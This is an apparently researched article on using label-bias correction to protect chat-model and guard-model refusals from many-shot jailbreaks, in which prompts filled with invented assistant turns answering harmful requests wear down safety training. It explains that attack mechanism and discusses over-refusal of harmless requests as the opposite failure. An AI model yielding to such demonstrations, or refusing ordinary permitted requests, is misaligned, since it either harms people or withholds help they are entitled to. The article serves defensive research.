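# Label-bias correction as a defence of refusals against manipulation through the prompt

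## Refusals, examples in the prompt, and what can go wrong

Language models that sort text into categories tend to favour one category whatever text they receive. Label-bias correction is a family of simple methods that estimate this bias and subtract it from the model's scores. A chatbot's refusal loosely resembles a category too, because the model either answers or declines each request. A many-shot attack weakens refusals by filling the prompt with many examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests. If those examples work by biasing the model toward answering, the same subtraction might undo the bias.

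### From scores to probabilities

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "learning" may be a single token or may split into "learn" and "-ing". At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, put the vocabulary of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, at 128,000 tokens. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, writes it in the standard form, with zᵢ for the logit of token i:

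P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

The same machinery can classify. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". In such a comparison the long sum under the fraction cancels, and what remains is a difference of two logits:

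ln( P(positive) / P(negative) ) = z(positive) − z(negative)

This quantity is the log-odds. Zero means even odds, and adding a constant to one of the two logits moves the log-odds by that constant, whatever the sentence. The log-odds of refusal are defined the same way, with refusing and complying in place of the two sentiments.

### What examples in the prompt do

A user can show a model a task instead of describing it, by placing a few solved examples before the real question. These examples are called demonstrations, and in-context learning is when the model picks up the task or pattern from them. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Only the prompt and the computation on it change. They also point out that demonstrations with wrong answers can still help, which suggests that much of what a demonstration conveys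 is the kind of task and the form of the answer.

In a harmless example from *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to label film reviews. The prompt had two demonstrations, "Subpar acting." labelled Negative and "Beautiful film." labelled Positive, followed by a new review to label. When they replaced the new review with the string "N/A", GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. An unbiased classifier would have given each label 50%, because there was no review to judge. In log-odds, the bias towards Positive is ln(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48. The bias depends on which demonstrations are used and their order. With four reviews in the prompt, reordering them alone could raise the accuracy of one small version of GPT-3 from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to a bias towards labels that are frequent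 in the prompt, near its end, or common in the training data.

GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones are steadier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested fifteen models, among them OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano, and found that reordering the demonstrations moved accuracy by a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points on average. Swapping in different demonstrations moved it by only slightly more. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread, while the GPT-3 figures are a worst and a best case, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.)

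Accuracy can also stay steady while many individual predictions change. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models with a block of demonstrations at different positions in the prompt. Placing the block at the end of the user's message flipped over 30% of the predictions in question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. For refusals, the individual flips matter because a harmful answer to one person does not make up for a needless refusal to another.

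### How a model comes to refuse, and how examples wear that down

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a model that continues whatever it receives. They then fine-tune it on pairs of prompts and good answers. After that, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The model learns to refuse in the stages after pretraining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally sorted requests into safe and unsafe, then trained the model to comply fully with safe requests and to decline unsafe ones with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

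A refusal produced by this process gets its probability from the same softmax as any other text, and that probability depends on everything in the prompt, including how the request sounds. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, which OpenAI had trained this way, two versions of a question about igniting fireworks. Both asked for the same technical details. o3 answered the version in dry engineering language and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

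An attacker can exploit that dependence on the prompt with demonstrations of compliance. Chat models receive conversations with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and the attacker can supply invented turns in which the assistant has already answered many harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that, with enough of these turns, in-context learning overrides the safety training and the model responds as the invented assistant would. They found the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 highly susceptible at 48 demonstrations.

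The weakness is common in open models but not universal. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) put between 4 and 128 demonstrations ahead of 1,404 harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the share of demonstrations that were harmful. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it stayed low throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI had trained that model against long runs of harmful demonstrations. Such training may be an alternative remedy that reduces the need for label-bias correction.

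### Two places where a refusal can happen

In the cases so far, the chat model itself declines. Many services add a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, the guard model receives written instructions together with the request (or the request and the answer), and the next token it generates is the label. Applying softmax to the logits of the two label tokens alone, such as "safe" and "unsafe", gives the probability of each label.

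A guard model is like the film-review classifier with different labels, so a correction designed for one fits the other with hardly any change. A chat model is harder to correct. It can refuse in countless wordings, so its probability of refusing is a sum over every answer that counts as a refusal, which no pair of tokens captures exactly. It also treats the attacker's demonstrations as part of the conversation it is continuing, whereas a guard model takes its instructions from the operator and normally receives the attacker's text only as material to judge. A correction that works on guard models may therefore not work on chat models.

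### Measuring failures in both directions

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that changing the number of tokens the model may generate could change the measured rate by up to 30%, so rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. The attack success rate also differs from the compliance rate in Dai and Patel's experiments, which counts every answer that is not a refusal, whether or not it is useful to an attacker.

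Over-refusal is the opposite failure, refusing a request that the model should have answered. A defence needs scores on both, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Three collections of test requests recur in this literature:

- HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours for attackers to try to elicit, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving images.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.
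- OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, contains 80,000 safe prompts that models may wrongly refuse, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a check.

### Two things called calibration

Zhao and colleagues named their correction "contextual calibration", by analogy with zeroing a weighing scale before use. They added in a footnote that this differs from the usual statistical meaning of the word, and the warning deserves more prominence than a footnote. Label-bias correction removes a lean toward one label. Confidence calibration makes stated probabilities match how often the model is right, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence turn out correct 80% of the time. The usual measure of the latter is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

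ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N the total.

A guard model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still classify requests badly. Suppose 60% of incoming requests are safe, and the model labels every request "safe" with 60% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but every harmful request gets through. Liu and colleagues found the reverse when they tested a guard model called WildGuard on prompts from known attacks. It classified them well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. A fall in ECE after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction has stopped any attack. To find out whether it has, one has to look at which labels changed.

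### The proposal

Let x be a request and C the prompt around it, demonstrations included. The proposal assumes that the log-odds of refusal split into two parts:

log-odds of refusal = s(x) + b(C)

The term s(x) comes from the request's content. The term b(C) is the refusal prior, which is the model's tendency to refuse given the surrounding prompt, before the request's content is considered. In an invented example, b(C) is zero for an ordinary prompt and a harmful request has s(x) = 3, so the model refuses it 95% of the time. A run of compliant demonstrations lowers b(C) to −4, which reduces the log-odds of refusal to −1 and the refusal rate to 27%. If the defender can estimate the −4 and subtract it, the log-odds return to 3.

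No one appears to have published a test of this whole procedure on a chat model's own refusals, so the argument for it must rely on tests of its parts. That argument needs four premises.

1. **A refusal can count as a label.** For a guard model it plainly does. For chat models the premise has become less safe, because Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a limited high-level answer, and a refusal that points to alternatives. A limited answer falls on neither side of a two-way split.

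2. **The prompt's influence is a bias separable from the request's content.** Zhao and colleagues found that the biases in GPT-3's classifications typically amounted to a simple shift, which is what the sum above requires. Refusals need not behave so neatly. If demonstrations about picking locks weaken refusals about burglary more than refusals about poisons, there is no single b(C) to subtract.

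3. **The defender can estimate that bias while an attacker controls part of the prompt.** The film-review experiment had no opponent. An attacker who knows that the defender takes a reading from "N/A" has a reason to write demonstrations that leave the reading normal and still weaken the refusal of real requests.

4. **Subtracting the bias costs few good answers.** An exact estimate would cost none, since harmless requests would also return to where they started. An estimate that overshoots by 2 takes a harmless request from log-odds of −2 to zero, and the model then refuses it half the time instead of 12% of the time. There is some reason to expect a price: across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. That figure compares different models, though, and a correction that acted only when demonstrations had moved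 the prior might escape the pattern.

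## Three label biases and whether refusals show them

Zhao and colleagues attributed GPT-3's erratic labels to three biases, and the proposal assumes that something similar happens to refusals. Their measurements date from 2021 and come from a model that was not trained to refuse, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The definitions are still in use, and later work has looked for the same biases in newer models.

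### The original experiments

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to predict the label that appears most often among the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews, then asked it to label a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, the model's predictions leaned heavily toward that label. The bias also appeared when the model had to complete factual sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four solved examples in the prompt, the model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among those four 24.7% of the time.

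Recency bias is a tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt. Two positive reviews followed by two negative ones strongly biased GPT-3 toward "Negative". With three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative, so the last example outweighed the other three. In the fact-completion task, the model overpredicted the answers from the first two examples by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those from the last two by 14.3 and 16.1.

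Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favour label words that are frequent in its pretraining text. On articles divided equally among 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, a label word's frequency on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the model chose it. This bias exists before anyone adds a demonstration, so *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) classes it as intrinsic to the model and the other two biases as contextual. An attacker who controls only the prompt can create a contextual bias but cannot change the intrinsic one.

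Zhao and colleagues found that, with one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability above 50% far too often. Raising the threshold for choosing "Positive" from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%. This is equivalent to subtracting a single constant, ln(0.68/0.32) or about 0.75, from the log-odds of "Positive" and keeping the threshold at 50%.

### What later measurements found

The broadest follow-up is by Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, who tested ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. Accuracy can hide a bias, so they also measured how unevenly a model performs across labels:

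RSD = (1 / acc) × √( (1/K) Σᵢ (accᵢ − acc)² )

Here accᵢ is the accuracy on items whose true label is i, acc is the overall accuracy, K is the number of labels and RSD stands for relative standard deviation. With eight demonstrations, RSD was still around 0.4, and more demonstrations barely reduced it. On a balanced two-label task, an RSD of 0.4 could mean 84% accuracy on one label and 36% on the other. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions made their accuracy more even across labels, but it often made their average probabilities more lopsided.

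Reif and Schwartz also varied the mix of labels among eight demonstrations on 197 two-label tasks. Bias hardly grew until one label made up more than 75% of the demonstrations. This effect is far milder than the GPT-3 result, but that is little reassurance for refusals, because every demonstration in a many-shot attack may show compliance, and bias did grow when the labels were that lopsided.

In other settings, a 75% majority of one label among the examples can be enough to bias a model's answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that answers Yes or No to whether another model's answer is correct. People accepted 56.5% of the answers in one test set. The judge accepted about 55% when its four examples were balanced, 86% when three were Yes, and 58% when three were No. On a second test set, the judge's acceptance rate was about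 20 points above the human rate when most examples were Yes, and it did not fall below the human rate when most were No.

The experiment used only one set of examples for each skew, and the Yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Ahmad and colleagues say the asymmetry arises because the judge already leans toward acceptance, and No-heavy examples must first cancel that lean. Their own figures fit that explanation poorly, since with balanced examples the judge accepted answers at about the human rate and its errors were evenly split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Whatever the cause, examples skewed equally toward Yes or No need not shift the judge's decisions by equal amounts. If refusals share this asymmetry, the experiment does not show whether refusing or complying would correspond to Yes.

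The order of demonstrations still affects recent models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten frontier models to place film reviews on a five-point scale after 25 demonstrations. Reordering the demonstrations changed between 10% and 33% of the predictions. Some of that may be noise, because repeating an identical prompt changed up to 16% in a separate check with random sampling. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, moving from tasks with five labels to tasks with two cut the share of changed predictions by 36 to 47 percentage points, so a choice between refusing and complying should change less with order than a rating on a five-point scale. Because these figures count changes in any direction, they show that order affects predictions but not that models favour the last label.

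Larger models tend to show less of these biases. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, repeated the four-review sentiment test and found less majority-label bias in larger and instruction-tuned models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, how the position of the correct option affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With five solved examples in the prompt, moving the correct option changed the accuracy of the tiny Qwen3-1.7B by up to 56.9 points and that of GPT-5.2 by 2.2. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. A defence built for a large current model would therefore correct a smaller bias than GPT-3's, at least on ordinary classification.

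### Can a refusal count as a label?

For older chat models the answer is nearly yes, because the opening words determine much of what follows. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-tuned Llama and Gemma models with their untuned versions and found that they differed most in the first few tokens of an answer. Starting an untuned model's answer with a phrase such as "I cannot" was enough to reduce its harmful output. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) likewise treats the first few tokens of a refusal as indicating a state on which the rest of the answer depends.

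This makes a cheap measurement possible. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, trained models that handle images and text to refuse questions outside a chosen subject. Alongside the share of questions refused, they used a refusal score, which they took from earlier work:

refusal score = ln( Σ P(t) for t in R ) − ln( Σ P(t) for t not in R )

R is a set of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I", and P(t) is the probability of token t at the first step of the answer. The score is the log-odds of refusal, assuming that the first token shows whether the model will refuse. Computing it takes a single run of the model, without generating an answer. Zhao and colleagues made the same assumption when they corrected free-text answers, adjusting only the first token because in their tasks it almost determined the rest.

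Refusals fit the assumption less well. Suppose an answer opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.30, "I" with 0.45 and anything else with 0.25. The score counts both "Sorry" and "I" as refusals, so it is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. But "I" also opens "I can help with that", and "Unfortunately" is missing from R. If a third of the answers that begin with "I" comply, and "Unfortunately" accounts for 0.05 of the remaining 0.25, the true probability of refusing is 0.65 and the log-odds are 0.62. If this error were constant, it would cancel when comparing two prompts, but demonstrations can change it because they teach phrasing. After forty demonstrations with answers that begin "Sure", a model's opening words may change more than its decision to refuse or comply.

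Refusals also vary after the first word. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) records refusals by one Qwen model that continue after "sorry" with "cannot", "can't" or "don't". *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the internal direction associated with wrongly refusing a harmless request diverges from the one associated with refusing a harmful request. The word "refuse" may therefore cover two processes, and a correction tuned on one could miss the other.

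#### Refusals that come late

A model can also begin to comply and then refuse. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 rarely did this. Across 800 attack prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model began 478 refusals within the first five tokens and only 2 later. The 70-billion-parameter model began 441 early and 2 later. The researchers attribute this to refusal position bias, meaning that refusals in safety-training data always come at the start of the answer. A model trained on such data has little practice at stopping once it has begun to comply.

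Those counts support the use of the refusal score, since almost every refusal is visible at the start. The same pattern is bad for safety, but training that corrects it makes the score less reliable. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues placed harmful openings of random length before safe answers in the training data, and also trained the model to prefer "sorry" as the next token at every point of a harmful answer. The attack success rate of the 70-billion-parameter chat model fell from 80.5% to 5.5% on an attack that disguises requests as code to complete. A model trained this way can refuse at any token, so a low score at the first token no longer means that it will comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) obtained late refusals without retraining, by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into a half-finished answer.

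#### Refusals settled before the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before the visible answer, and they may decide whether to refuse during that reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models with 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of reasoning for each request and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers that shared the same reasoning agreed much more than answers that shared only the request. In GPT-OSS-20B, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.003 once the reasoning was fixed. The first token of the visible answer therefore mostly reflects a decision already made in the reasoning.

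To find where in the reasoning the outcome is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model generate the rest again each time. They used 32 requests per model whose outcome depended on the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on a larger one's output, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, an opening in which the model was "trying to figure out" how someone might do it led to an average compliance of 0.98, while an opening that described someone asking the model how to do it always led to refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

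Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, instead place the critical moment late, just before the answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through the reasoning and dropped sharply at the end. (They also call this probability a "refusal score", but it is a different quantity from the log-odds above.) Because the probe learned from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, the early plateau may show that it detects harmful requests rather than an intention to refuse. The late drop has firmer support, since disabling about 3% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, brought attack success rates below 10%.

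The two accounts cover some of the same models and do not fully agree. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that both the internal state and the written reasoning play a role. Altering the internal state of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reversed 39% of refusals when the reasoning stayed fixed, and 94% when the model could rewrite its reasoning under the same alteration. Some choices may form before a model writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict at that point whether a model would call an external tool. Calling a tool is a different decision from refusing, and early prediction does not always replicate. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) failed to reproduce it for multiple-choice answers in a 7-billion-parameter model, although it used a weaker reader than the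 original work.

Sampling complete answers and counting refusals avoids this problem. It handles odd wordings, late refusals and hidden reasoning, but it is slow and coarse. With 25 samples, one compliant answer gives log-odds of refusal of ln(24), or about 3.2, and a model with any stronger tendency to refuse will usually refuse in all 25, as if it were certain to refuse. The method also still needs a rule for answers that are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. So the first premise holds reasonably well for older chat models, but it holds for reasoning models only if the label describes the finished answer.

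### A bias, or a correct reading of the prompt?

Suppose three of the four example reviews in a prompt are positive. If the reviews to be labelled are half positive and half negative, a lean toward "Positive" is an error. If they come from the same source as the examples, and three quarters of that source is positive, the best classifier should lean toward "Positive" by ln(3), or about 1.1, in log-odds. The scores shift by the same amount in both cases, so whether the shift is a bias depends on facts outside the prompt.

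The second description fits a many-shot attack well, because the assistant in the prompt's invented dialogues would answer the next request. The developer still wants a refusal, so answering is a safety failure, but it is not necessarily a bias that ignores content.

A content-blind bias shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every request, including a blank input such as "N/A", so the defender can measure the bias on that input and subtract it. A learned rule such as "harmful requests get answered" might lower the log-odds by 4 for a harmful request but leave them unchanged for "N/A". The defender would then measure a shift of zero and subtract zero.

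### The three biases in refusals

A model with the counterpart of majority-label bias would comply more because it has seen more compliance. Many-shot attacks fit this pattern, as does Dai and Patel's finding that compliance in several open models rises with the share of harmful demonstrations. But both results are equally consistent with the model having learned the rule that harmful requests get answered. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the number of compliant answers fixed and varying whether the requests they answer are harmful. If the cause is a bias toward the label "comply", the harmfulness of those requests should not affect how often the model complies.

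*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports something close to a one-example version of that test, and the result goes against the simple bias. The study gave nine commercial models 60 mildly contentious requests, each for a negative opinion about some class of institutions. All nine complied less often when they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic than when the request came alone, with an average drop of about 18 percentage points. One earlier turn is far fewer than a hundred, and these requests are not dangerous, but a model that merely repeated the majority label would have complied more often after the harmless question.

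Jordan's experiment is also the best evidence on recency, whose counterpart would be a lean toward whatever the model did last. After refusing an extreme request on an unrelated topic, five of the nine models complied significantly less with the contentious one, by at least 11.8 points. Two, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, complied more, by 16.8 and 10.7 points. The drop in the five looks like recency bias until one recalls that a harmless answered question lowered compliance as well. Jordan did not test a harmless question on an unrelated topic, so the effect of the refusal is mixed up with the effect of changing the subject. The evidence for a general recency bias in refusals is weak, and its direction depends on the model. (Where in a prompt a defender should place an example of refusal is a separate, practical question.)

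Another comparison bears on whether the prompt's influence can be separated from the request. Jordan placed the same 60 extreme requests before either a milder version of the same request or an unrelated one, changing only the pairing. If the log-odds of refusal were s(x) + b(C), where x is the request and C is the earlier turns, changing the pairing would not change the average log-odds. But all nine models complied more after refusing the related request, seven of them significantly. Opus 5 complied about 66% of the time with the related pairing and 46% with the unrelated one. The test is inexact because it compares compliance rates rather than log-odds, but a simple sum would not easily produce a gap that large.

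Earlier work cited by Jordan gives the proposal some support. It found that models encode refusal separately from their assessment of harm. If so, demonstrations could weaken refusal while leaving the assessment intact, which is roughly what the proposal assumes. Even then, they might weaken refusal more for some requests than for others.

Of the three biases, common-token bias has the least close counterpart in refusals. Taken literally, it would favour refusals in familiar wording, which none of these experiments tests. A more useful analogue is a tendency to refuse that comes from safety training and is present even in an empty conversation. Guard models do favour one label on blank input, but the evidence suggests that chat models' refusals depend mostly on content. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material that models sometimes refused and rewrote each as a request for an explanation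 of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in all four new attempts. A strong tendency to refuse regardless of content would have led them to keep refusing. Where such a tendency does exist, the developer may have intended it, and a defence against manipulated prompts should not remove it.

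## How label-bias corrections work

Jordan's results suggest that a prompt can change the model's response to some requests more than others, which the sum s(x) + b(C) cannot express. A third term makes room for it:

log-odds of refusal = s(x) + b(C) + i(x, C)

The content term s(x) and the context term b(C), or refusal prior, are as before. The new term i(x, C) is the interaction, the part of the prompt's influence that depends on the request. To give each term a definite value, write L(x, C) for the log-odds of refusal when request x follows prompt C, and choose an ordinary prompt C₀ and a fixed panel of reference requests. Then:

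- s(x) = L(x, C₀), the log-odds after the ordinary prompt.
- b(C) = the average of L(x, C) − L(x, C₀) over the panel.
- i(x, C) = L(x, C) − s(x) − b(C), which is whatever remains.

These definitions make the equation true of any model, but label-bias correction also assumes that the interaction is small. Suppose the panel consists of a burglary request and a poisoning request, and demonstrations about picking locks lower the log-odds of refusing them by 5 and 1 respectively. Then b(C) is −3, and the interactions are −2 and +2. A defender who estimates b(C) perfectly and subtracts it still leaves the log-odds of refusal 2 too low for the burglary request and 2 too high for the poisoning request.

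*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar split from Bayes' rule. It divides the gap between a model's log-odds and the true log-odds into a "label marginal shift", which is the same for every input, and a "class conditional shift", which varies with the input. It shows that most earlier corrections amount to assuming that only the label marginal shift exists.

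Some evidence suggests that prompts act additively on log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models a language model's log-odds between two concepts as the sum of a constant, a term that grows with the number of examples in the prompt, and a term for steering (adding a vector to the model's internal state). This sum predicted the joint effect of examples and steering well. But it has no term for interactions with individual requests, so the good fit does not show that such interactions are small. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* adds that the context term shifts with each new example, and shifts more when the example is more surprising to the model. If refusals behave the same way, an example in which a harmful request is answered should shift a safety-trained model more than an ordinary solved example.

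### Contextual calibration, with a worked example

In contextual calibration, the defender keeps the whole prompt but replaces the real input with a content-free one such as "N/A", and records the probability p₀ of each label. The defender then divides each label's probability on the real input, p, by its p₀, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

corrected P(label) = [ p(label) / p₀(label) ] / Σ [ p / p₀ ]

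With two labels, the division is a subtraction in log-odds:

corrected log-odds = L(x, C) − L(N/A, C)

Suppose an attacker has filled a prompt with compliant demonstrations, and after this prompt the model refuses a blank input with probability 0.20. The odds of refusal are then 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4, so the correction multiplies the odds of refusal by 4 for every request. This adds ln(4), about 1.39, to the log-odds.

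| Request | Refusal probability before | After correction | Outcome at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.30 | 0.63 | Refused |
| Borderline but harmless | 0.25 | 0.57 | Refused |
| Plainly harmless | 0.05 | 0.17 | Answered |

For the harmful request, the correction gives refusing a score of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and complying a score of 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, so the corrected probability of refusing is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.875) = 0.63. If the defender applies a threshold, the correction blocks the harmful answer, but it also blocks a good one. A chat model that sampled its decision from the corrected probabilities would still answer the harmful request 37% of the time.

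#### What should a blank input score?

Contextual calibration adjusts the label probabilities so that a blank input, such as "N/A", gets even odds. This suits classifying film reviews, where "N/A" is no more positive than negative, but a chat model has no reason to refuse "N/A" half the time. If a model that nobody has attacked refuses a blank input 1% of the time, the standard correction multiplies the odds of refusal by 99. This raises the probability of refusing a harmless request from, for example, 2% to 67%.

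The three-term equation shows where this error comes from. The reading on a blank input includes that input's own content term, s(N/A), which is strongly negative for a chat model. To remove it, the defender can take a second reading after the ordinary prompt and subtract only the change:

L(x, C) − [ L(N/A, C) − L(N/A, C₀) ] = s(x) + i(x, C) − i(N/A, C)

The result equals s(x), the log-odds before the attack, when the prompt shifts the real request and the blank input equally. This version is closer to what a defence needs, but it can be much weaker. If the model in the worked example would refuse a blank input with probability 0.30 after an ordinary prompt, the correction adds only 0.54 to the log-odds. The probability of refusing the harmful request then rises from 0.30 to 0.42, still below the threshold.

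In a conversation, the defender must also find the real request before replacing it with "N/A". In a labelling task, the operator knows where the demonstrations end and the input begins, but a many-shot attack may arrive as one long message with the real request at the end.

#### Which content-free input?

Zhao and colleagues averaged the readings from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. In one sentiment test, correcting with this average raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.0%. "N/A" alone gave 74.2%, the word "the" 69.1%, and a random string of letters 79.3%, so the reading depends on an arbitrary choice of blank. The method can still be very effective. When the largest GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics without demonstrations, the correction raised its accuracy from 22.0% to 59.7%.

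Dividing by a very small reading can produce an enormous correction. The version of contextual calibration in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* stops the divisor from falling below 10⁻¹⁰, which prevents division by zero but is too low to prevent enormous corrections.

### Other ways to estimate the context term

#### Random words from the task

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that a task's vocabulary alone can bias a model, and that testing with "N/A" does not reveal this bias. They asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to label tweets as hateful or neutral. Given random English words, it favoured neither label. Given random words drawn from the tweets, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were nearly balanced and the random words had no coherent meaning.

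Domain-context calibration builds 20 nonsense texts from the task's own words, each as long as an average input. It averages the model's label probabilities over these texts, then divides the probabilities for each real input by that average. Contextual calibration divides by the label probabilities for the input "N/A" instead. On three tweet-labelling tasks without demonstrations, domain-context calibration raised GPT-J's average F1 score from 56.0 to 65.9, while contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9.

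For refusals, it matters where the random words come from. Words from harmful requests would probably make the model more likely to refuse, and a defender who subtracted the refusal tendency measured with them would remove part of what makes the model refuse harmful requests. The defender could avoid this by also measuring the tendency with the same words after an ordinary prompt, and subtracting only the difference.

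#### Pointwise mutual information

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, started from a different problem. A model has to divide its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer. Asked what someone should use to submerge themselves in water, it may give "Bathtub" so much probability that little remains for "Whirlpool bath", even if only the latter is on the list of options. Their score measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer y:

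score(y) = ln P(y | question) − ln P(y | domain string)

The domain string is a short text that sets up the kind of answer expected but leaves out the question's content. For "The bar closed because", it is "because". On that set of cause-and-effect questions, using the score raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 85.2% to 89.2%. Statisticians call the score the pointwise mutual information between question and answer, here restricted to a domain.

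The method's one attraction for refusals is that it can score whole sentences. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a stock phrase, and dividing by its general probability would keep it from being chosen merely because it is common. But if the domain string leaves out the attacker's demonstrations, the division corrects only for the model's built-in preference for certain wordings. If the string follows the demonstrations, the method becomes contextual calibration with the domain string as the blank input.

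A later variant subtracts the log-odds for the same request without demonstrations, which in the notation above gives L(x, C) − L(x, C₀) = b(C) + i(x, C). This would be harmful here because it removes the content term and leaves the attacker's influence.

#### The average over a batch

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, argued that supposedly blank inputs can still have content. In a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, using "N/A" for both the sentence and the question makes them match, which biases the model toward saying yes. On this task, contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of the smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9%.

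Batch calibration uses real, unlabelled inputs instead. It averages each label's score over M inputs that share the prompt, then subtracts that average. In log-odds:

corrected log-odds = L(x, C) − (1/M) Σⱼ L(xⱼ, C)

Batch calibration needed about ten inputs to estimate the label bias well, and it can update the estimate as a running average with each new batch. Over 13 tasks with one demonstration per class, the smaller PaLM 2 averaged 66.2% accuracy without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

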